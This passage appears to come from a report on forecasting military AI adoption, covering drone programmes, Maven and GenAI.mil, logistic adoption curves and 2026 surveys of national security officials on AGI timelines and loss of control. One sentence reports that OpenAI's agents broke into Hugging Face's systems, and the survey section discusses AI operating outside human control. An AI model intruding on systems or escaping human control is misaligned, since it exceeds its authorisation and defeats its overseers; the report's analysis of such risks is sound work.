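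Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a weapon acted alone, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator's approval, and the wreckage doesn't show which mode it was in. The 2031 median therefore combines forecasts of when a large country will field such a weapon and of when there will be convincing public evidence. The first date could be several years earlier than the second.

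Forty-eight forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031.

### Neural networks in nuclear command

Secrecy had an even larger effect on a set of forecasts about nuclear weapons. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), Metaculus assembled "Pro Forecasters" from the most accurate 2% of its users. They estimated the chance that each of the United States and China would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command system by January 2028, and that credible public reports would confirm it by January 2038. The median estimates were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

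The forecasters thought China was more likely to do it than the United States, although these figures seem to show the opposite. They expected China to go first because it had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to work around, but they also thought the public was less likely to find out if China did it. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of doing it and a 35% chance that it would then become public, for a combined chance of 0.6 × 0.35 = 21%. For China, the same person gave 70% and 15%, for a combined chance of 10.5%. Quoting only the combined figures therefore reverses the order of the two countries and greatly understates how likely this forecaster thought the event itself was.

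The question would settle as "yes" if a network planned a missile's path or removed noise from a radio signal, even if it didn't decide whether to launch. The forecasters considered these the most likely uses, with older software checking the results. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI noise filter would be compatible with that agreement.

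The same forecasters estimated when the United States and China would each field an armed uncrewed vessel outside tests and exercises. Their median forecast was September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China. Both dates have passed, but the outcome is hard to judge. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 100 surface and underwater vessels to the Middle East that year for reconnaissance and attack. That total doesn't distinguish armed vessels from unarmed ones, but if any of them carried weapons on operations, the forecast for the United States was roughly right.

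### Generals' estimates

Mark Milley, who chaired the American Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2023, guessed in July 2024 that a quarter to a third of the US military would be robotic in ten to fifteen years, or between 2034 and 2039. In November 2020 General Nick Carter, then head of the British armed forces, had suggested that an army of 120,000 in the 2030s might include 30,000 robots, or a quarter of the total.

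Neither general gave a probability, and Milley's estimate could mean several things. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. If robots count alongside people, a force that is one-third robotic needs half as many robots as people, or about 650,000. If only aircraft count, the forecast was already true when Milley made it, because American units had thousands of small drones. If the share is measured by value, even 650,000 drones would count for little, because at $5,000 each they would cost $3.25 billion, about a quarter of the price of one new aircraft carrier. Carter's version is better because it gives the numbers of robots and soldiers.

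Generals know about programmes that outsiders don't, but they also want governments to pay for those programmes. Their estimates are useful evidence of what they would like to buy.

### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023 as a way to offset China's advantage in numbers. It was supposed to give American forces "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems by August 2025, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) put it. These would be cheap enough to lose and include aircraft and vessels.

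The Pentagon missed its target of "multiple thousands". T. S. Allen, who had run the project until a few months before the deadline, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" and that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is secret, but "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, so the Pentagon delivered less than half of what it had promised.

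Officials' progress reports did not help predict this. A year before the deadline, Hicks said the programme was on track, according to Responsible Statecraft, and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office in charge, told Harvard's Belfer Center the same. Officials may have been counting contracts, since a factory order can be on schedule long before a soldier has a drone. Allen still claimed "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). That claim is defensible if the goal was to buy drones, but the official target was to field them.

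Replicator's supporters make a better argument when they say its larger purpose was to teach the Pentagon to buy drones faster (The Washington Times, November 2025). The only way to test this is to look at what the Pentagon bought afterwards. The Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’* noted that a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the project and concentrated on larger attack drones. In July 2026 the Pentagon merged that group and the Defense Innovation Unit into a single office for unmanned systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

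### Small drones by the ten thousand

Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's $1.1 billion programme for small attack drones, runs a series of contests called Gauntlets. Companies bring their drones to a military base, soldiers and evaluators try them, and the companies with the best drones receive orders. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that 30,000 drones from the first round were on their way and that it would order 60,000 more in September, according to *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX.

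The second round was a fairly realistic test. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) reported that 49 companies entered 79 designs at a qualifying event in June. In August the finalists had to find and hit a target 15 kilometres away or fight at close quarters, partly at night and against jamming. Each finalist had about five weeks to supply 120 drones with live payloads, according to Executive Gov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. The judges also looked at each company's supply chain.

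Roblin reported in August that component shortages had slowed deliveries from the first-round winners of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program (*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, 2026). The Pentagon still announced the second round's winners in September and planned to buy about 60,000 of their drones (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). It had met its date for choosing suppliers, which is much easier to meet than a delivery date.

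The round was worth $300 million, or about $5,000 a drone, according to Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions*. At that price, money is not the main obstacle. The Pentagon had directed the Army to equip every squad with small attack drones by the end of September 2026. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* (2026) reports that on 17 September the officer in charge, Colonel Gregory Merkl, told reporters the Army had fielded 10,000 and was fielding another 30,000, enough for every squad. He said it still had to qualify pilots at squad level. Soldiers also needed places to practise under jamming, which requires agreement with the civil aviation authorities.

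Buying 40,000 drones at $5,000 each costs $200 million, roughly the price of two F-35 fighters. The Army could meet its quantity target and still have squads that can't use their drones because they have no qualified pilot. In a large war, 40,000 drones would also last only six days if the Army used 200,000 a month, a rate that the armies in Ukraine have reached.

The Pentagon's largest announced delivery in 2026, reported on 4 November, was more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. They cost about $782 million. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of these, or roughly 95%, were defences against drones, and about 1,300 were attack drones.

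Even so, 1,300 attack drones in one year is more than Replicator had delivered in two. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that American forces set up their first squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East in December 2025, using a cheap design called LUCAS. This gives Replicator's supporters some evidence that the Pentagon had learned to move faster, but a war with Iran in the same region probably contributed at least as much to the faster pace.

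### Wingmen, vessels and Ukrainian robots

Larger aircraft are on a slower schedule. In 2023 the US Air Force began planning around a fleet of 1,000 uncrewed "wingmen", jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and follow instructions from the fighters' pilots. The figure was an assumption for estimating costs, and the first batch is much smaller. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force wants working squadrons before the end of the decade, so it is too early to tell whether it will meet that target.

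Ukraine has set higher targets for drones and met at least one of them. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised a million drones for 2024, and the defence ministry later reported supplying more than 1.2 million. Operators control most of them remotely, as they do the explosive boats that Ukraine used to sink several Russian warships in 2024. The ministry also planned to supply 15,000 ground robots in 2025. Units use these robots, which are also remotely controlled, mainly to carry supplies and bring back the wounded.

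AI guidance is spreading from a much smaller base. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year. The kits let a drone track a target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. At 200,000 drones a month, 33,000 kits would equip about five days' supply. A forecaster who treats Ukraine's drone totals as a measure of autonomy will therefore predict its widespread use far too early.

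The table sets the main targets against what was publicly known by December 2026.

| Programme | Promised quantity | Promised date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | "Multiple thousands" of autonomous systems fielded | August 2025 | Hundreds fielded, thousands more on contract |
| Drone Dominance, first round | 30,000 small attack drones | 2026 | Deliveries under way in June, slowed by parts shortages in August |
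| Drone Dominance, second round | 60,000 small attack drones ordered | September 2026 | Winners announced in September, with the number for each company left to the contracts |
| US Army squads | Attack drones for every squad | 30 September 2026 | 10,000 fielded and 30,000 on the way by 17 September, but too few trained pilots |
| US Air Force wingmen | 1,000 as a planning figure | First squadrons before 2030 | Two prototypes flying since 2025 |
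| Ukrainian drones | 1 million | End of 2024 | More than 1.2 million, by the ministry's count |
| Ukrainian ground robots | 15,000 | End of 2025 | In wide use for supply and evacuation, with no independent count |

Ukraine did best where it had the most urgent need and the simplest product. Its million drones were mostly small machines that workshops could assemble from commercial parts, and front-line units used them up within weeks. The American programmes had to meet stricter rules about components, safety and training, and until 2026 no war required them to move faster.

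### Maven and GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models, spread faster than anything else in the table. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports 1.2 million users by April 2026, and *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports over 1.3 million by early May. The department has about three million soldiers, civilians and contractors, so more than 40% of them had tried it within five months.

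The count includes anyone who has logged in, even once, and the Pentagon had told its staff to use the site. Officials reported tens of millions of prompts by May. Even 50 million would be fewer than 40 per person, or about two a week. Some units had made much more use of AI. A Pentagon official said staff of the XVIII Airborne Corps wrote a set of operations orders in six weeks that would normally take them nine to twelve months. The department also deployed 100,000 AI agents during the Iran war to make up for a shortage of staff. These accounts come from officials, and nobody independent has checked the quality of the work.

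Maven took longer to spread. Analysts began using it in 2017, and by 2025 it had about 20,000 active users. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces combined it with Anthropic's Claude to sort satellite and surveillance data, and the software suggested hundreds of targets with their locations. Maven is very widely used, but a human is still in the loop by the account of Defense Secretary Hegseth, who told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

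An army can also stop using software much faster than it can replace its tanks. Claude was the only AI model cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks until the dispute over its use in weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and by May it had signed agreements with other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Forecasts of how many units will use a particular AI product should allow for the chance that a contract dispute will sharply reduce the number.

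### Cost and organisational change

Michael Horowitz offered a general explanation for such differences in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argued that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial cost per unit and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. The unit cost is lower when civilian customers have already paid for the development. Armed forces find change hardest when they are old, define their purpose narrowly and experiment little.

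The innovations he studies differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise itself around aviation, so very few countries have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are also expensive, but a state can add them without rebuilding its existing forces. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet many established militant groups were slow to adopt it because it conflicted with their habits and beliefs.

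GenAI.mil required little new spending and little organizational change. Google and its competitors had already developed the models for civilian customers, the staff already had computers, and each extra user costs little. Officers who use it to draft reports stay in the same unit under the same commander. Maven required more, because it changes how intelligence and targeting staffs divide their work and depends on classified data from many sources. This difference probably explains why the two systems spread at such different rates within the same department.

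Small drones are cheap, but using them requires more organisational change than their price suggests. Someone in each squad has to learn to fly them, someone has to repair them, and commanders have to manage radio frequencies down to the lowest level. Merkl's complaint about training fits the theory well. Ukraine reorganised by creating a separate service for unmanned systems in 2024 and letting units choose much of their own equipment. Wingman aircraft are expensive, and they are also disruptive because the Air Force has to decide what a fighter pilot's job is when robots do part of it.

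One weakness of the theory as a forecasting tool is that analysts tend to judge how hard it is for an organisation to change after seeing whether it did, whereas they can usually measure a weapon's price in advance. Forecasters can reduce this problem by writing down beforehand which units must retrain, who loses influence and whose budget shrinks. The theory is also better at predicting how fast a technology will be adopted than how valuable it will be. A chatbot used by forty per cent of a workforce may have less effect on a war than the 1,300 attack drones.

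### A logistic curve for adoption

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. A few units experiment, others follow when they see the experiments succeed, and growth slows when only reluctant or unsuitable units are left. The simplest version is the logistic curve, which METR also uses for success rates. On this curve, the *odds* of adoption (the share of units that have adopted divided by the share that haven't) grow by a constant factor in each period.

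Suppose the share of battalions using a certain robot every week rises from 10% to 25% in three years. The odds have then tripled, from 10/90 (1 to 9) to 25/75 (1 to 3). On the curve, they keep tripling every three years.

| Years after the 10% mark | Odds | Share of battalions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 12 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

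Half of the battalions have the robot three years after the 25% mark, and 90% have it nine years after that mark. A straight line through the first two points would rise five percentage points a year, reaching 50% five years after the 25% mark and 90% thirteen years after it.

Two early measurements are a weak basis for such a forecast because a small counting error can shift it by years. If the true shares were 12% and 22%, the odds only doubled, and the curve would take about five more years to reach 50% and fourteen to reach 90%, which is five years later than first forecast for 90%.

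The curve also needs a ceiling, which is the largest share of battalions that could use the robot. If the robot suits only 60% of battalions, the same rise from 10% to 25% leads to 43% after three more years and 58% after nine, and adoption never reaches 90%. When adoption is at 25%, this forecast is almost impossible to tell apart from the one without the 60% ceiling. Congress's goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 included no estimate of how many could usefully be unmanned.

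### When war or budgets break the curve

The formula omits replacement rates, which limit how fast adoption can rise. The curve is steepest around the 50% mark, where it rises by about nine percentage points a year. An army that keeps its armoured vehicles for 30 years replaces about 3% of them annually. Even if every new vehicle were unmanned, the unmanned share could not rise by more than about three points a year unless the army scrapped good vehicles early or added robots to its existing fleet. This limit does not apply to small attack drones, which units use up and reorder, or to software, because an update can reach every computer in an army overnight.

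War can raise both the limit of adoption and its growth rate. If fighting made the odds triple every year instead of every three years, adoption would go from 25% to 50% in one year and to 90% in three. Something similar happened in Ukraine with small attack drones, which were improvised weapons in 2022 and standard equipment by 2024. A peacetime curve fitted in 2021 would not have predicted this, and the Hamburg experts had no reason to allow for it.

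Budgets usually make adoption slower than the curve predicts. In the autumn of 2026 Congress again used a stopgap bill to fund the government, this time until 11 December. Under such a bill the Pentagon generally can't start new programmes or increase production. If a freeze holds the share at 25% for two years, the share reaches 50% in five years instead of three, and 90% in eleven instead of nine. Cancelling a programme causes a longer delay, as it did with the ground robots of Future Combat Systems, because the next programme may have to start near zero.

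The share can also fall, which a logistic curve does not allow. The United States bought about 27,000 mine-resistant trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan and disposed of many of them when those wars wound down. Ukraine's drone units could also shrink after a ceasefire, as stored drones age and pilots return to civilian life. A forecast for 2035 based on wartime purchases therefore has to include an estimate of how long the war, or the fear of another one, will last.

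## What national security officials expect, 2024 to 2026

Until 2026 hardly anyone had asked the people who run American defence and intelligence when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). In 2026 she helped the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, to survey them. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents answers from 111 practitioners on when machines will match humans and what prevents the armed forces from using the AI that already exists.

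### Who answered

The institute sent 350 invitations and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and just under half of that group have worked for the Department of Defense. The respondents include former under secretaries and retired generals.

The team recruited this convenience sample through professional networks and respondents' suggestions. Some 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. More named technology policy (55%) than defence and weapons (35%) as a main area of expertise. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, supported the work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI important. The results are therefore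 weak evidence of what an average colonel or budget officer expects, and better evidence of the views of officials who would draft a policy on AGI.

The survey opened shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. It closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Respondents might have been more pessimistic about losing control of AI if they had been asked a month later.

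### AGI in 2032, superintelligence in 2038

The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and an "ASI-like" system as one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. Neither definition mentions cost or requires a robot body.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), respondents named the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The median year was 2032 for a 50% chance and 2040 for a 90% chance. Eighty per cent of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035.

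The practitioners' 50% and 90% dates were eight years apart, compared with 35 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, but the two groups were equally uncertain relative to how far away their dates were. The practitioners' dates were six and 14 years away, a ratio of 2.3. The dates from Müller and Bostrom's respondents were about 27 and 62 years away, which gives the same ratio.

Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave their three years in an impossible order, such as a 90% year earlier than the 50% year. The team kept these respondents' 50% years and discarded the other two. Because of these errors, the 2040 date deserves less trust than the 2032 date.

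The AI researchers' date of 2042 is for high-level machine intelligence, a harder threshold than the one for the practitioners' date of 2032. It also comes from an averaged curve, while the practitioners' date is their median best guess.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues observe that their dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and cite the Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI. The harder question on "general" AI, which had a median of October 2032 in July, is a better match. The agreement adds little evidence in any case, because people who work on AI policy have probably read the forecasts.

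For the move from AGI to superintelligence, the median year was 2038. That is six years after the median for AGI, yet the survey gives the median gap as five years. Both can be correct, because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. Three invented respondents show how:

| Respondent | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
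| General | 2032 | 2037 | 5 years |
| Analyst | 2035 | 2040 | 5 years |
| Median | 2032 | 2038 | 5 years |

The median year for AGI is the general's forecast and the median year for superintelligence is the diplomat's, so none of the three forecast the gap between the two medians.

Twenty respondents said the move from AGI to superintelligence would never happen, which could also explain the discrepancy. Their answers give no gap between the two, but can still be counted as very late dates when calculating the median year. If the 2038 figure excludes them, it is too early for the panel as a whole. Assuming all 111 answered, including them would move the median from the 46th of the 91 dated answers to the 56th. The survey also found that 81% expected superintelligence within ten years of AGI. If that is 81% of those who named a year, it is about two-thirds of all respondents.

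### Losing control

Respondents also estimated the chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The institute's press release misreported the median as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. At the launch, the lead author said respondents were "very confident" that it would, which the median does not support.

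Another widely quoted result is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than ten million people before 2050. Only 56 people gave usable answers for both the risk and the acceptable level, so the 61% is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the sample. Many of the others said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level, so their view of the risk is unknown.

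Of the respondents, 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56% wanted a ban on weapons that can kill without human authorisation. The survey therefore gives weak support to forecasts that American officials will block autonomous weapons, because the majority for a ban was narrow even in a cautious sample.

### The objection to AGI as a planning term

Several respondents rejected the questions about dates. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence are not "useful constructs to inform policy". Another argued that the armed forces can improve their capabilities without taking a view on whether AGI is likely. Others suspected AI companies of adjusting the definition to attract investors.

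The second argument is right about most purchases. A navy that wants software to find submarines can test whether it does, without deciding whether it is generally intelligent. The argument works less well for decisions that depend on many abilities arriving together, such as how many analysts to recruit for thirty-year careers. Officials making those decisions need some view of the general pace of AI progress, even if "AGI" is a poor name for it.

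In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with several specific ones. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI by what systems can do in areas such as cyber operations, biological weapons, deception and military research. An intelligence officer could then look for evidence of each ability separately. Harrigan also wanted the department to study whether it should run a secure, centralised project to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

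### What holds the armed forces back

In written answers about what would help or hinder the military's use of AI, respondents mentioned staffing most often. They said the armed forces need people who understand what AI can and can't do, and that the government lacks specialists who can check a supplier's claims.

Many others blamed data. Military records sit in separate systems that can't exchange information, often at different levels of classification. An AI system can't combine a maintenance log with a supply record it can't access. One respondent thought data architecture mattered more than talent, computing power or doctrine.

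About a quarter of the answers on constraints concerned slow procurement, and a large group of respondents blamed the culture behind it. They described officials with almost no tolerance for a failed programme, and one complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control". The team sorted these optional comments with the help of language models and then read them in full. The comments show which problems came to mind, but not how much delay each causes.

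Procurement is not slow for everything. GenAI.mil avoided most of the obstacles the respondents described because it put commercial software on ordinary office networks. Within months, it raised the number of staff who had used the department's generative AI tools from 80,000 to well over a million, according to testimony in *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). In May the department also began to address the shortage of skills with a 180-day pilot that places AI experts in operational units (Collins, 2026).

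Testing is slower. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that companies release new frontier models many times a year. The department may be using different models by the time it completes the assessments. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year don't count as major, although the most powerful systems may have very few users.

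### Will AI outrun the institutions or speed them up?

Together, these answers put human-level AI about six years away and describe a department that struggles to connect its databases. The two views are consistent, since the first concerns feasibility and the second adoption. But they lead to opposite predictions about how fast the armed forces will use advanced AI.

Capability may outrun adoption. AGI could exist in a company's data centre in 2032 while most military units still use older models on incomplete data. The Pentagon's planning calendar supports this view, because its five-year spending plan for fiscal 2028, which the services were already preparing in 2026, runs to 2032. Officials were therefore budgeting for 2032, the median forecast year for AGI, before anyone knew what the technology would look like. The respondents also seem to expect robotics to take longer. Only 57% expected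 AI combined with robotics to produce benefits within ten years, although 80% expected AGI by 2035. This gap is consistent with hardware lagging behind software, though "unsure" answers may explain part of it.

The other possibility is that very capable AI will remove the obstacles. By the survey's definition, an AGI-like system would know as much as a human data engineer, instructor or contract lawyer. Running thousands of copies could end the shortage of skilled people. The copies could also clean up records, write the software that links old systems and draft procurement documents. On this view, today's obstacles are a poor guide to 2032 because they are mostly shortages of work that AGI could do.

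The strength of that argument depends on how much of the delay is work and how much is waiting. Suppose a new planning tool takes 24 months to reach its users, of which 12 are work that AI could do and 12 are waiting for budgets, security approval and test results. If AI does the work ten times as fast, the total falls to 13.2 months, and no further speedup of the work could bring it below 12. If leaders also halve the waiting, the tenfold speedup brings the total down to 7.2 months.

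AI can shorten the first half by itself, but the second half exists because Congress wants to control spending and commanders want somebody to be accountable. Better AI may lengthen the second half, since a more capable system gives security officials more to check. Leaders can decide to wait less, and in 2026 they said they would. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, wrote in its January AI strategy that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". In the same strategy, the department judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

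The second prediction is therefore more convincing for software that helps staff analyse and plan. The first is more convincing for weapons, because they need factories, live tests and legal approval. Evidence about which prediction is right could appear before AGI arrives. If AI agents are removing obstacles, the time between a model's public release and its routine use on classified networks should be getting shorter.

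### The committee that has to prepare for AGI

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study these questions. Section 1535 of the same defence act required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it. Its other members include the services' second-ranking officers, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The list omits the under secretary for policy, one of the officials who must approve autonomous weapons, but the Secretary can add other representatives.

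The committee has to do several things:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI
- analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models and supporting technologies over several time horizons
- assess how rivals may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- study how advanced AI would affect commanders, and how humans could override it
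- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure required, with measurable goals
- develop defences against rivals' use of advanced AI.

The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), an earlier bill by Senator Mike Rounds, called the committee the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, but the name had changed by December 2025. The act doesn't define AGI, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the provision. Unless the committee writes its own definition, nobody will be able to check its forecasts.

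Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had created the committee or held its first meeting. The act doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may still have met on schedule. It has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before its report is due. It also has no budget or staff of its own, and its busy members may leave the work to subordinates.

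In a letter on 3 March, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. He wanted the committee to examine whether AI could speed up its own development enough to give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would notice if China came close. Banks wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be rapid or slow, and advised the Pentagon to prepare for both.

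### Who will have frontier AI in 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, asked how many states and companies will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. The answer matters to armies no matter when AGI arrives. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from 30 April to 16 June 2026, most of them from people in North America.

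Respondents used a slider to show how many capable actors they expected, from two or three at one end to dozens at the other. Forty-six per cent leaned towards concentration and 54% towards diffusion. Only 10% chose a position near the middle, so the average would describe a future that few of them expected.

The share expecting concentration fell sharply with age, from 61% of those aged 35 to 49 to 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group was the largest. Weighting the three groups equally raises the overall share to 49%, so the small majority for diffusion depends on the ages of CFR's members.

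The split probably comes from different beliefs about technology. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that one camp expects better AI to keep requiring more computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs to make such AI cheap. Some respondents may also have misread the question. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines the frontier as moving over time, so a country that in 2035 could build only the best systems of 2026 would not count. Anyone who overlooked this would have been too inclined to predict diffusion.

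If two or three companies control the best models, a contract dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic can cut off a large part of an army's supply. Supply is safer for both the army and its enemies if dozens of actors can build these models.

### Planning without a date

CFR used its two sliders to define four scenarios for 2035. For example, "contested hegemony" combines concentrated AI with fragmented international rules, and "inclusive governance" combines widespread AI with common rules. More than 80% of respondents expected fragmented rules, so most of their answers fall into two of the four scenarios.

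Other planners have preferred scenarios to dates. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out five problems that AGI could create for national security: a sudden decisive weapon, a shift in the balance of power, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI that acts on its own, and instability. A government can prepare for each without deciding when AGI will arrive. In October 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from disappointing progress to highly capable systems that people could barely control. Harrigan's amendment would require war games on scenarios like these and response plans based on the games.

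The method is to test a plan against every scenario and prefer one that does tolerably well in all of them. This protects planners from relying on a single median, but they still need rough probabilities to decide how much to spend. Suppose an army can spend $100 million on joining up its databases. The work will save $400 million if highly capable AI arrives by 2032 and $50 million if it doesn't. With a probability *p* of early arrival, the expected saving exceeds the cost when

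400*p* + 50(1 − *p*) > 100

which means when *p* is above about 14%. An official who expects AGI in 2032 and one who gives it only a 20% chance by then should both approve the project. They would disagree about one that paid off only above 40%.
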